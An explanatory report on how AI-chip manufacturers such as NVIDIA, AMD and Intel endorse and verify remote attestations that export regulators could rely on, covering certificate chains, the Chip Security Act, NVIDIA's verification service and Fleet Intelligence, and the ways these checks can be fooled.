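# The chip manufacturer as endorser and verifier of attestations made to regulators

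## The parties to a chip attestation and what each is trusted for

An AI accelerator is a processor built to train and run artificial intelligence models. The best known are the data-centre graphics processors made by the American company Nvidia. Many recent accelerators can produce signed statements that identify the individual chip, the firmware it loaded and the security settings that are on. Engineers call this remote attestation, because it lets someone assess a machine they cannot inspect in person. Governments that license the export or use of these chips are interested in it because they cannot station inspectors in every data centre, but a chip can send a new statement every day.

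The regulator did not build the chip and does not control the building where it sits. It therefore needs an endorser to vouch for the chip and a verifier to judge the statements the chip sends. Often the chip's manufacturer does both.

### Signatures, certificates and trust anchors

A digital signature depends on a pair of numbers called keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature over a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one character of the message has changed. A valid signature therefore shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this message. It does not show that the message is true or, on its own, who holds the key.

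A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given person, company or device. Certificates can form a chain, in which each one certifies the public key used to check the signature on the next. The chain must start from a trust anchor, a public key that the checking party has stored in advance and accepts as authoritative.

### The roles

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, has a common vocabulary for attestation. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) defines a set of roles and the messages that pass between them. The document is informational and prescribes no protocol. Any company, agency or machine may take on a role.

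The *attester* is the device. Inside it, one component measures another, typically by taking a cryptographic fingerprint of the code about to run, and signs the result. The signed claims are the *evidence*. On many devices, measurement happens in layers. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a machine whose read-only memory measures the bootloader, which then measures the operating system kernel. The read-only memory is a root of trust that nothing measures, so knowledge of its quality has to come from outside the device.

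That knowledge comes from the *endorser*, typically the manufacturer, in a signed statement called an *endorsement*. One common form is a certificate for a public key whose matching private key exists only inside the chip's hardware. A *reference value provider*, again typically the manufacturer, supplies known-good measurements to compare the evidence against. The *verifier* takes the evidence, endorsements and reference values, applies an appraisal policy, and issues an *attestation result*. The *relying party*, here the regulator, acts on that result under its own appraisal policy.

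Two more roles set the two policies. The *verifier owner* decides what counts as acceptable evidence, and the *relying party owner* decides how to use a verdict. Neither handles evidence, but a lenient policy can let a bad chip through even when every signature is valid.

### One report, from accelerator to regulator

Suppose an export licence obliges a foreign operator to run approved firmware on a particular set of accelerators, and the regulator wants confirmation every week. A typical exchange would go like this:

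1. During manufacture, the chipmaker arranges for a private key to sit inside the chip and signs a certificate for the public half. With each firmware release it also publishes reference values.
2. The verifier sends the chip a random number. The chip must include the number in its reply, so the operator cannot replay last month's evidence.
3. The chip measures its firmware, reads its settings and signs these claims together with the random number.
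4. The verifier follows the chip's certificate chain up to the chipmaker's root key, which it holds as a trust anchor, and checks the signature on the evidence. It then compares the measurements with the reference values and applies its policy. Old firmware may be perfectly genuine and still fail, for instance because it has a known flaw.
5. The verifier signs a verdict.
6. The regulator checks that signature against the verifier's public key and applies its own rules. Is this chip on the licence? Is the verdict recent enough?

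The regulator stores the verifier's key as its trust anchor, and the verifier stores the chipmaker's. In this exchange, the regulator does not check the chip's signature. It relies on the verifier to confirm that the signature is valid, and the verifier relies on the chipmaker to confirm that the signing key belongs to a real chip.

### Passport and background check

The verdict can reach the regulator by two routes. In one, the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, receives the verdict and later presents it to the relying party, as a citizen gets a passport from one office and shows it to another at the border. For a data centre, the operator collects the verdict. Birkholz and colleagues list three ways the process can fail: the evidence does not satisfy the verifier's policy, the verdict does not satisfy the relying party's policy, or the verifier is unreachable.

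In the background-check model, the attester gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it unread to a verifier and receives the verdict directly from it. The relying party is like an employer who contacts a candidate's former employers.

The passport model saves regulators work, because one verdict can serve several of them and none has to handle evidence. But the operator chooses when to ask for the verdict, and the regulator sees only the conclusion. Under the background-check model, the regulator chooses the verifier and the timing, and it can keep a copy of the evidence for another verifier to appraise later. However, evidence can contain sensitive details of the operator's systems, and this model may expose them to the regulator as well as to the verifier. A regulator can also run the verifier on its own machines, which merges the roles of regulator and verifier.

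Neither route changes the source of the verifier's confidence in the chip.

### The verifier's dependence on the endorser

A verifier can examine the hardware only through the evidence, and a fake chip could produce evidence that looks flawless. In the typical design that Birkholz and colleagues describe, the verifier therefore trusts the device indirectly, through an endorser that vouches for the device's ability to produce evidence securely. An endorsement may cover how the chip resists attack, protects secrets and measures its own software. The verifier keeps the endorser's key among its trust anchors and can then trust every device that the endorser vouches for.

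A verifier can limit its trust to particular chips by storing their individual keys instead of the manufacturer's key. An owner with many machines can also narrow the trust required by running an endorser that covers only those machines. Before the verifier stores a chip's key, however, somebody must still establish the key's origin, either by checking with an endorser or by analyzing the security of that specific device.

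The architecture does not specify how a verifier should validate a device's signatures, although Birkholz and colleagues regard this as critical to security. Two schemes can therefore use the same terms but differ greatly in how much they rely on the manufacturer's unverified claims.

A relying party can also ask the verifier to attest to its own state before accepting its verdicts. This helps defend against malware on the verifier's servers. It would do little if the verifier runs the intended software but its owner has set too lenient a policy, unless the evidence also covers the policy.

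### Who may hold each role

One entity may hold several roles, and the architecture allows any combination. For an AI chip the realistic candidates are these:

| Role | Who may hold it | What the regulator trusts the holder for |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | The accelerator, or a server that gathers evidence from several accelerators | Measuring correctly and keeping its private key secret |
| Endorser | The chipmaker; possibly a server builder, importer, inspector or owner | Certifying only genuine devices that measure and sign as described |
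| Reference value provider | The chipmaker, another firmware author, or a laboratory that has examined the firmware | Listing only measurements of acceptable firmware |
| Verifier | The chipmaker, a cloud company, an independent firm, or the regulator or its agent | Judging the evidence as the policy requires and reporting the outcome faithfully |
| Verifier owner | Usually the operator of the verifier; possibly the regulator | Setting a policy strict enough for the regulator's purpose |
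| Relying party | An export licensing office, a domestic regulator or a treaty body | This is the regulator itself |
| Relying party owner | The ministry, agency or group of treaty members that directs the relying party | Deciding which verifiers and verdicts count |

**The concentrated arrangement** is the one in which the chipmaker is endorser, reference value provider and verifier at once. It will usually write the verifier's policy as well. NVIDIA runs a verification service of this kind. A regulator that accepts the verdicts of such a service has to believe all of the following:

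- The private keys behind the chipmaker's certificates exist only inside genuine chips, with no copies at the factory or anywhere else.
- The chip's root of trust measures what it should, and has no hidden mode in which it reports something different.
- The firmware behind the reference values does what the chipmaker's documentation describes.
- The service applied its stated policy to the evidence that the chip actually sent, and signed what it found.
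- No intruder, employee or government has made the company depart from any of this for a particular chip or customer.

If someone other than the chipmaker verifies the attestations, the regulator no longer has to trust the chipmaker's verification service. A laboratory that works out its own reference values can also reduce reliance on the chipmaker's account of its firmware. But as long as the chipmaker is the only endorser, the regulator still has to make the same assumptions about the keys and the root of trust.

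When one company supplies the certificates, the reference values and the verdict, the regulator also loses the cross-check of an independent verifier, who could object if the evidence and reference values did not match. There may then be no one able to contradict a mistake or a lie in any of the three. The background-check model helps somewhat, because the regulator at least holds the evidence.

### Why regulators want the reports: the US Chip Security Act

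The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smuggling undermines the restrictions. *Tracking AI Chips*, by CSET, a policy research group at Georgetown University, describes the smuggling as large-scale and calls location verification a key proposal for better enforcement. According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

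The Chip Security Act is the main American attempt to make chips traceable after export. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, sponsors it. In June 2026 Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a detailed version for the House's annual defence bill. Within a year of enactment, the Department of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for data-centre AI chips exported to, or moved within, foreign countries. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern, meaning a country under a US arms embargo or any other that Commerce names. The text allows:

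- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination;
- periodic attestations by a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another entity that Commerce considers reliable, confirming that all the chips are accounted for;
- location checks by "ping", through a trusted landmark server and secure software or firmware;
- other mechanisms, or combinations, that Commerce finds can demonstrate with significant confidence that no diversion has occurred.

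In this list, "attestations" means a company's assurances about its stock, which need not involve signed evidence from a chip. Only the ping clearly calls for a response from the chip itself. Commerce may vary the mechanism by region and party, so the Act could pass and still produce few chip attestations in the RATS sense.

Using a ping to locate a chip shows why the endorser matters. A server at a known place sends a challenge, the chip signs it and returns it, and the server measures the round-trip time *t*. No signal travels faster than light, so the signer is at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the signer within about 1,500 kilometres. Delay can only make the signer seem farther away. But the bound applies to whatever holds the private key. If someone had copied the key into a box near the server, the chip could be on another continent.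 The chipmaker's certificate links the key to one exported chip.

Huizenga's text also does not direct Commerce to require any location mechanism that needs physical hardware changes, so a ping system would probably have to use the keys and roots of trust that chipmakers already build in. The text does not specify who would run the landmark server or appraise the replies.

Commerce may keep a record of the location and current end-user of every covered chip. It may demand the information it needs for this from anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, distribution or export. In RATS terms, Commerce is the relying party, and no one fills the role of verifier.

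**Who must report diversion.** The final rule "may include" a duty to inform the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency that administers export controls, when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. Signs of tampering would also trigger the duty, and those responsible would have reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism before reporting. The text does not name those responsible, and Commerce must ask for public comment on which categories of persons the rule should cover. The requirements exclude companies that fabricate chips but do not design them, which suggests that the duty would fall on designers such as Nvidia rather than their contract manufacturers.

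The scheme also does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch or reach chips inside the United States, and Commerce may waive its requirements if they unduly burden American competitiveness and certain other conditions hold. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), by a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, fairly points out that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, and that an operator with warning can move incriminating items before the inspectors arrive.

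Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia representatives have privately told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, that the company could implement the tracking, although its trade association had publicly called the mandates potentially infeasible.

The bill dates from May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026 (*HR-3447-119*). The bill's supporters then turned to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence bill that Congress passes every year. In July, unnamed sources cited in *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Senator Banks's office, 2026) expected the Senate's defence bill to include the Act and two other chip measures. Beijing objected (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).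 The legislative tracker BillTrack50 shows that the motion to take up the Senate's defence bill was withdrawn on 23 July.

The measures regained momentum in November. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) quoted the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, on a "developing consensus" for limiting China's access, after a scandal involving an executive of Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner that the US government suspects of helping China obtain restricted chips. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, agreed to attach all three measures to the NDAA. Faisal described Scott's approval as the last one needed, as House and Senate leaders had already agreed. As of 4 December the Act was not yet law. The negotiators' text was still to come, possibly within days, and the final wording may differ from the June version.

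On 30 November, Nvidia announced that "neocloud" customers outside the United States, specialist firms that rent out AI computing, must adopt its Fleet Intelligence software. Faisal reports that the software can track processors for US government audits. If Commerce accepted the software's output as a chip security mechanism, Nvidia could both vouch for the chips and tell the government where they are.

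## How a chipmaker vouches for the identity of its chips

Chipmakers give chips their private keys and certificates in broadly the same way. They differ in whether the company could produce a chip's signature without having the chip, and this difference matters a great deal to a regulator.

### From a fused secret to a signed report

A chip's identity starts with a secret number, usually stored in fuses, which are microscopic links that the factory burns once and no one can restore. The chip uses the secret to compute a private key and the matching public key. The chip can generate the secret internally and release only the public key, or factory equipment can generate it, write it to the fuses and then either erase or keep its own copy. The finished chip behaves the same in every case, so a regulator cannot tell by testing it which method the factory used.

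The factory then reads the public key from the chip, and a certificate authority, a system that holds a signing key and issues certificates, signs a device identity certificate for that key. Companies normally lock the root key away, because signing chip certificates with it directly would mean using it on every production line. Instead, they use it to certify a few intermediate keys, and use those to certify the chips. If someone steals an intermediate key, the company can revoke that key's certificate while verifiers keep the same root key as their trust anchor.

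A chip that signed all its reports with one permanent key would have a weakness. If flawed firmware ever exposed the key, a firmware update would not help, because the thief would still have it. Many devices therefore derive their keys in layers, under a scheme called the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), from an industry body called the Trusted Computing Group. Let *s₀* be the fused secret, *h₁* the fingerprint of the first piece of firmware to run, and *h₂* the fingerprint of the next. In outline, the device computes

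*s₁* = F(*s₀*, *h₁*) and *s₂* = F(*s₁*, *h₂*),

where F is a one-way function, meaning that its output does not reveal its inputs. The device generates a key pair from each result and blocks access to *s₀* before the first firmware starts. Each layer's key also signs a certificate for the next layer's key, with the fingerprint of the next layer's firmware in it. If someone alters the firmware, the device ends up with a different key and a certificate that shows the altered fingerprint.

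For example, the BlueField-3, a network card for data centres, has a chain of six certificates, according to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. The top three come with the card's software image. The factory adds the fourth and stores it in write-protected memory, and the card generates the fifth and sixth at every start. The fifth contains a fingerprint of the hardware configuration and the first changeable firmware, and the sixth contains a fingerprint of the firmware that runs afterwards. The card signs its reports with the sixth certificate's private key.

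Layering limits the damage from a firmware flaw. A thief who gets *s₂* cannot compute *s₁* from it, and the stolen key stops being useful once verifiers require newer firmware. A flaw that exposes *s₀* is far worse, because the thief can then compute every key the device will ever have.

### NVIDIA's chain for data-centre GPUs

NVIDIA's GPUs attest as part of confidential computing, a mode that protects data from the machine's operator while the chip processes it. Much of the design is secret, but Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed it for the H100 GPU in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, using patents, NVIDIA's open-source driver code and messages they intercepted between the driver and the chip.

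They found that the factory burns a device identity key into each H100, and that only one security processor inside the GPU has access to it. At start-up, the GPU mixes its fused secret with measurements of particular firmware to derive a separate attestation key, much as in DICE. The verifier receives five certificates:

| Certificate | Signed by | What it asserts |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Itself | This is NVIDIA's root key |
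| Model | Root key | This key may issue certificates for a GPU model |
| Provisioner | Model key | This key may certify individual GPUs |
| Device identity | Provisioner key | This key belongs to one genuine NVIDIA GPU |
| Attestation | The GPU's own device identity key | This key signs the GPU's reports |

The GPU supplies the last two certificates, and NVIDIA's driver supplies the other three. The verifier discards the driver's copy of the root certificate and uses its own stored copy, because a tampered driver could supply a false root and a false chain beneath it. The verifier then checks the report, which contains 64 records, each with a fingerprint of a component such as firmware or configuration.

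NVIDIA has described who holds the keys in the certificate chain for the switch trays that connect GPUs within a rack. An internal service manages the root key, and the second-level key is at the company's headquarters. There are third-level keys for each manufacturing facility, which sign the certificates of individual devices. The arrangement for GPUs may differ in detail, but NVIDIA publishes a device root certificate with second- and third-level intermediates beneath it. If the factories hold the keys for GPUs too, someone who controlled a single factory's key could create a false GPU identity without access to headquarters.

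A certificate stays mathematically valid after its key leaks, so a verifier also has to check whether the issuer has revoked it. NVIDIA uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) for these checks. Gu and colleagues saw the verifier send NVIDIA several OCSP requests during a single attestation, starting with the device identity certificate and moving up the chain.

According to NVIDIA's *API Documentation*, a request for a certificate's status identifies the certificate by its issuer and serial number, and the signed answer is "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The worked example concerns a certificate for H100 reference values rather than for a GPU, and its answer is valid for 24 hours. A verifier that relies on a saved answer could miss a revocation for up to a day. The verifier can optionally include a random number in the request to get a fresh answer. NVIDIA's sample command omits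 this number and does not check the answer's signature. This is harmless in a demonstration, but a regulator who copied the command would accept an answer forged by anyone on the network.

Under the internet standard for OCSP, a "good" response only has to mean that the issuer has not revoked a certificate with that serial number. The issuer may never have issued one. The service helps against stolen keys, but it is not a register of the chips NVIDIA has made.

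### Whether Intel and AMD can compute a chip's key

NVIDIA's confidential mode works only with a protected virtual machine on the server's main processor, which typically comes from Intel or AMD. A complete attestation of a server can therefore depend on two chipmakers.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that AMD's processors sign with a key that the chip derives from its fused secrets and firmware versions. When the firmware version changes, the key changes too, and the chip needs a new certificate. To get one, a customer sends AMD the product name, the chip's identifier and the version numbers. AMD returns a certificate containing the public key, even though the request did not include it. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) adds that AMD generates each certificate on request, does not store it, and will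 issue certificates for firmware it has not yet released.

AMD could do this from a stored list only if the list were enormous. For the processor generation called Milan, the permitted version numbers allow 128³ × 256 combinations, or about 537 million public keys per chip. The specification lists an error for version numbers above the latest, so the service may accept fewer in practice, but a chip sold years ago still needs a new certificate after each security update. AMD probably keeps the chip's secret, or something derived from it, and computes the public keys when it needs them, in which case it could compute the private keys too. The specification does not confirm this, and there are mathematical methods for deriving a series of public keys without the private ones, so the inference is strong but not certain. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026), however, states as a general fact about such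 processors that the vendor knows either the signing key or the secret behind it.

AMD also offers an alternative key for cloud companies that do not want to reveal which chip a customer is using. AMD derives these keys from a seed it keeps for each company, so it can compute them by design. Certificates for these keys leave out the chip's identifier, so a regulator that wants to count chips would have to reject them.

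Intel has historically given each processor two secrets, a "root provisioning key", which underlies attestation, and a "root sealing key", which protects customers' data. Citing older documentation, heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX* reports that Intel stored a copy of the provisioning key in tamper-resistant hardware at a guarded data centre, but did not store the sealing key. Intel still says that it removes all traces of the sealing key from its systems after burning it into the processor. According to heise online, it no longer publishes documentation on the provisioning key.

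Intel publicly describes its procedure for servers with several processors. When the machine is assembled, its processors agree on shared platform keys. These go encrypted to Intel's registration service, which checks each processor against Intel's database of genuine hardware. The service then uses the platform keys to generate the public key that Intel certifies. Anyone who can do that can also generate the private key. Intel says the platform key alone cannot unlock data that a customer's program has encrypted for storage. This protects customers' secrets from Intel, but it does not prevent forged reports, which are the regulator's concern.

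NVIDIA, by contrast, says that in its GB200 switch systems, only the devices that sign with the identity keys have access to them. Its GPU design would not require it to keep copies, because NVIDIA certifies each GPU's identity key once, at the factory, and the GPU certifies its own new attestation key when the firmware changes. The claim is therefore plausible for GPUs too, but nobody outside the company can confirm it, because the certificates would be the same if NVIDIA had secretly kept copies.

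### What an endorser can do, and who would notice

A chipmaker can certify a key that is in no genuine chip by generating a key pair on an ordinary computer and signing a device identity certificate for it. Every check of the certificate chain would succeed, and the computer could report whatever its owner wanted. It could also answer location pings in place of a real accelerator. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that the design of attestation does not stop a manufacturer and a spy agency from certifying such a key together, potentially without detection.

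If a regulator records each chip's device identity certificate at export, it could spot a false certificate that gives the same chip a different key. A certificate for an invented chip is harder to catch, though the regulator could compare the number of identities with sales and customs records. According to IETF's *AMD Key Distribution Service*, AMD's service has no methods for enumeration, so the regulator could not get a complete list of identities from it.

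An endorser that can recompute a real chip's key can sign a forged report with that key, under the chip's real certificate. No mathematical test would distinguish the forged signature from the chip's own. An outsider would notice only if the forged and genuine reports contradicted each other, for instance by showing different firmware at the same moment. Recording certificates at export therefore protects a regulator against a substituted key, but not against an endorser that has a copy of the real one.

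The chipmaker can revoke a chip's certificate or refuse to issue one. The chip's operator notices a revocation quickly because attestations start to fail, but the reason is hard to judge. A regulator sees the same "revoked" status whether the company has found a stolen key, wants to punish a customer or is obeying an order from its government. A failure to revoke is much harder to notice. If the company learns that a key was stolen but leaves the certificate in force, outsiders see nothing unusual unless someone else discovers the theft. NVIDIA has a web page for reporting compromised certificates, but the company decides what to do about each report.

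An online status service could also give different answers to different people. Because the answers are signed, two verifiers who asked about the same certificate at about the same time could compare their answers and prove a contradiction. Intel and AMD both publish revocation lists, which make this harder because everyone should receive the same file. However, a standard list identifies certificates by serial number, and AMD gives every chip certificate the serial number zero, so its list apparently cannot single out one chip.

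A chipmaker's power to refuse certification depends on how often its chips need new certificates. An NVIDIA GPU leaves the factory with its identity certificate and does not need another after each firmware update. Intel and AMD certify keys for particular firmware versions, so every security update gives them another opportunity to refuse. Customers can reduce this risk by fetching certificates early. AMD's are valid for seven years, and a copy on the customer's own server keeps working even if AMD stops answering requests. The operator would notice an outright refusal at once, but a regulator might not know whether the chipmaker had refused or the operator had never asked.

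The chipmaker chooses what a chip's certificate says. An AMD chip certificate includes the product name, the chip's identifier and the firmware security levels. A regulator who relies on such fields has only the chipmaker's word that they describe the hardware. If a chipmaker labelled a restricted accelerator as a slower model that it may freely export, the signatures would all be valid, and a remote regulator would see an approved product. An inspector with physical access to the chip could detect the false label by measuring the chip's speed or examining the silicon.

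Timing tests might provide a partial remote check of a chip's identity. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) identifies a GPU by small differences in the timing of its memory system, without a key from the vendor. But the method is intended for consumer cards, so it is better seen as a sign that independent checks are possible than as a ready tool for data-centre accelerators. An endorser can also mislead by omission, for example by issuing a certificate without the identifier that would let a regulator notice that one chip is producing attestations for two.

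A chipmaker can learn who is checking which chip. NVIDIA's status service receives the certificate's serial number, along with the network address and time of the request. If a verifier asks about the device identity certificate, NVIDIA can learn which agency is examining which GPU. AMD receives the chip's identifier in the request's URL, and Intel requires a subscription from anyone who fetches chip certificates. A treaty body that checked an unusual group of chips before an inspection could thus reveal its plans to the chipmaker, and perhaps to the chipmaker's home state.

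Outsiders can't see what the chipmaker does with its request logs, but a verifier can give it less to log. Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation* explains that Intel's newer scheme lets a verifier download certificates occasionally and store them, so Intel doesn't have to take part in each attestation. For NVIDIA's service, a regulator could send its requests through an intermediary that also queries many unrelated chips. Reusing saved answers also reduces the number of requests, but the verifier then learns about revocations later.

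### What a valid certificate does not prove

A device identity certificate does not show where a chip is or who owns it, and it stays the same if the chip is sold or stolen. Sakurai notes that existing attestation cannot show which organisation manages a machine, so an attacker can present a machine in their possession as one in a well-guarded data centre. The regulator needs separate evidence of location and ownership, which must be tied to the same chip.

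The certificate also does not show that the chip keeps its secrets well. Asad and colleagues describe an attack on AMD's Milan processors in which researchers used a chain of firmware flaws to extract the secret from which the chip derives its signing keys. An attacker with that secret could forge reports for any firmware version under certificates that AMD had properly issued. In an attack called TEE.fail, other researchers obtained signing keys from Intel processors by inserting a device between the machine and its memory. An operator who wants to deceive a regulator has the physical access such attacks require, but designers of confidential computing generally assume that whoever houses the machine will not tamper with the hardware in this way.

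A chip could also have hidden functions. Gu and colleagues scanned the control registers of an H100, which software uses to configure the chip, and found that 1,042 fields still returned values after the confidential mode had closed off nearly all the rest. Nothing suggests that these are backdoors, but NVIDIA does not document what they do, and the researchers called on it to explain them. A certificate cannot settle the question, because the company that signs it also designed the registers. Open-source hardware would make such questions easier to settle.

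The signed report does not cover all the relevant software either. A user in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* describes loading a modified GPU driver and finding that the check still passed. A reply explains that the GPU signs measurements of its own firmware and fuses, and that NVIDIA's attestation does not check the driver directly. The server's main processor has to attest to the driver instead.

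A certificate covers only the chip that presents it. An operator with 1,000 licensed accelerators and 200 smuggled ones can submit 1,000 valid reports and omit the smuggled chips. To find them, a regulator needs other evidence, such as sales records, power consumption data or a site visit.

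## How a chipmaker's own verification service reaches a verdict

A valid certificate chain identifies the chip that signed a report, but someone must still judge whether the firmware and settings in the report are acceptable. NVIDIA offers to do this for its own GPUs through the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), which opened in July 2023 with support for the H100. NVIDIA's *Introduction* describes it as a cloud service that saves customers from running their own attestation infrastructure.

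### One appraisal

A request to NRAS contains a random number, the GPU architecture, and each GPU's evidence and certificates. The random number, or nonce, is 64 hexadecimal characters long, according to NVIDIA's *Attest GPU V3*. NRAS checks that it matches the nonce the GPU put in its signed report.

The match proves that the report is recent only if someone other than the operator chose the number. Otherwise, the operator could save a report from a day when the GPU ran approved firmware and submit it months later with the same number. NVIDIA's list of checks includes no other test of a report's age. The regulator should therefore choose the number, send it to the operator, and check that it appears in the verdict.

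NRAS also checks the GPU's certificate chain, queries NVIDIA's status service to see whether the company has revoked any of the certificates, and verifies the signature on the report. It confirms that the firmware identifier in the certificate matches the one in the report.

NRAS then fetches the reference values, which NVIDIA publishes in signed files called reference integrity manifests (RIMs). It gets two for each GPU from NVIDIA's RIM service, one for the driver version and one for the vBIOS, the firmware that starts the GPU. It checks each file's signature, certificates and version, and makes sure the two files do not give competing values for the same measurement. Finally, it compares the values with those in the GPU's report. This does not check the driver itself, despite the driver file's name.

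The service returns a bundle of signed tokens, one with the overall verdict and one for each GPU. The overall token contains a fingerprint of each GPU's token, so an operator cannot replace a failing GPU's token with one from a healthy GPU without causing a mismatch.

### What the token contains

Intel (2026) publishes an example in which one of two GPUs fails. In shortened form, it looks like this:

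```
"x-nvidia-overall-att-result": false
"GPU-0":
    "ueid": "8372...1204"
    "x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-signature-verified": true
    "x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-nonce-match": true
    "measres": "success"
"GPU-1":
    "ueid": "3129...8465"
    "x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-signature-verified": true
    "x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-nonce-match": true
    "x-nvidia-gpu-driver-rim-version-match": false
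    "measres": "comparison-fail"
```

The second GPU's signature and nonce are fine, but its measurements do not match the reference values. The versions of the reference files do not match the GPU's versions either, so the cause could be a wrong file and not tampering. One failing GPU makes the overall result false for the whole group. A regulator would mainly need these claims:

| Claim | Meaning |
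|---|---|
| `x-nvidia-overall-att-result` | Whether the attestation as a whole succeeded |
| `eat_nonce` | The random number, which the regulator should compare with the one it sent |
| `ueid` | The identifier of the GPU, which the regulator can look up in its licence records |
| `x-nvidia-cert-status` | Whether a certificate is valid, expired, invalid or revoked |
| `measres` | Whether the measurements match the reference values |
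| `secboot` | Whether secure boot, which restricts the firmware that can start, is on |
| `dbgstat` | Whether debugging functions are enabled |
| `x-nvidia-attestation-warning` | A warning that NVIDIA has put a certificate on hold |

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* does not specify which individual claims decide the overall result. Intel's sample policies check secure boot separately, and a regulator should check the debugging status as well.

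The regulator's software should also accept only "success" as the value of `measres`. NVIDIA's current list gives "success" and "fail", but Intel's example has "comparison-fail", which comes from the first version of the token. Software that rejected only "fail" would let the GPU in that example through. The first version could also show which measurements differed, with the expected and actual values. The lists for later versions include no such claim, so a regulator would learn that something was wrong with the firmware but not which part.

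The verdict applies to the moment when the GPU signed its report. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup, which suits a customer who wants to check a machine before sending it secrets. A regulator who wants to check the machine after that has to request new attestations, preferably at times the operator cannot predict.

### Fleet Intelligence

Fleet Intelligence is NVIDIA's monitoring service for operators with many GPUs. NVIDIA first announced it as optional software that customers install themselves. On each server, the operator installs a program called an agent, which sends data to a portal that NVIDIA hosts. The service is free for GPU owners, and the agent's source code is public.

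NVIDIA's *Data collection rationale* lists what the agent sends, including each GPU's serial number and model, the driver and firmware versions, and the server's public IP address. The agent also reports power use, temperature, memory use and the share of time that the tensor cores, the circuits that do most AI arithmetic, are active. It sends health data every minute by default. A regulator could learn from this data that a large group of GPUs had run near full load for weeks, as they might when training a large model, but not what the model was.

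For the integrity check, the agent collects signed evidence from the GPU and sends it to NRAS, which returns a pass or fail. According to NVIDIA's *Configuration*, the check runs every 24 hours by default, and the operator can shorten the interval to five minutes or switch the check off. The operator can also exclude categories of data, such as machine information.

NVIDIA notes that the integrity check works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Fleet Intelligence monitors Hopper GPUs such as the H100 but does not attest them, even though NRAS can appraise them. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* show that version 1.4 extended monitoring to Ampere and Ada Lovelace chips, including the A100. For the large stock of older accelerators, a regulator would therefore get an inventory without signatures from the GPUs themselves.

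Customers log in to NVIDIA's portal to see the integrity check results on each machine's status page. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* gives a default retention period of 365 days, which the customer can change. NVIDIA has access as the host, but a regulator would normally have to get the results from the operator or from NVIDIA.

An operator can now request an inventory report signed by NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *Reports* recommends these signed reports for regulatory compliance and audits, and anyone can check the signature. The inventory data includes each server's original enrolment time, which NVIDIA keeps even if the server later re-enrols. It also includes the time of any removal by the operator or the service, so an operator who withdrew a server before an audit would leave a record of the removal.

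The signature shows that the report came from Fleet Intelligence and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the data was true when it arrived. The agent runs on the operator's own server, and an operator could modify the public code to send false serial numbers or make busy GPUs look idle. The GPU signs the attestation evidence, but NVIDIA describes no such signature on the rest of the data. The report omits servers that never enrolled, and the operator can also filter it by location, group or tag, so a regulator should insist on an unfiltered one. Bugs can also introduce errors. Until version 1.3, the inventory showed duplicate serial numbers for GB200 GPUs, which could have made a count inaccurate.

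Fleet Intelligence is weaker still as evidence of location, because the data NVIDIA lists contains no measurement of position. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* infers from the portal's grouping of GPUs into "compute zones" that the software can detect where they are, but a zone is only a label. An IP address gives a rough location at best, and an operator can route traffic through another country. The article is right that the software is of limited use against smugglers because it is opt-in.

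### Intel's composite attestation

A customer can send Intel's verification service, Intel Trust Authority, evidence from an Intel processor and up to eight NVIDIA GPUs in one request. Intel appraises the processor's evidence itself and forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's verification service, NRAS. Intel then checks the certificate behind the token NRAS returns and copies the claims into its own token, which it signs. Intel calls this composite attestation and describes the two services as independent verifiers.

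Intel and NVIDIA run separate verification services, but each service examines a different device. If NVIDIA wrongly passes a GPU, Intel's token will contain the same wrong verdict. Intel's examples show the GPU claims without NVIDIA's signature, so a regulator who receives only Intel's token has to trust Intel to have copied them correctly.

Suppose Intel and NVIDIA each have an independent 1% chance of reporting a bad GPU as good. If both appraised the GPU and the regulator required both to pass it, the chance of a false pass would be 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. In the composite arrangement, an error or lie by either company is enough to cause one, so the chance is nearly 2%. Whatever the real percentages, adding Intel in this way cannot make the GPU verdict more reliable than NVIDIA's own.

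If NRAS does not respond, Intel's service returns an error and no token, even though it could have appraised the processor alone. Intel can instead run a local GPU verifier, but that verifier still needs reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA.

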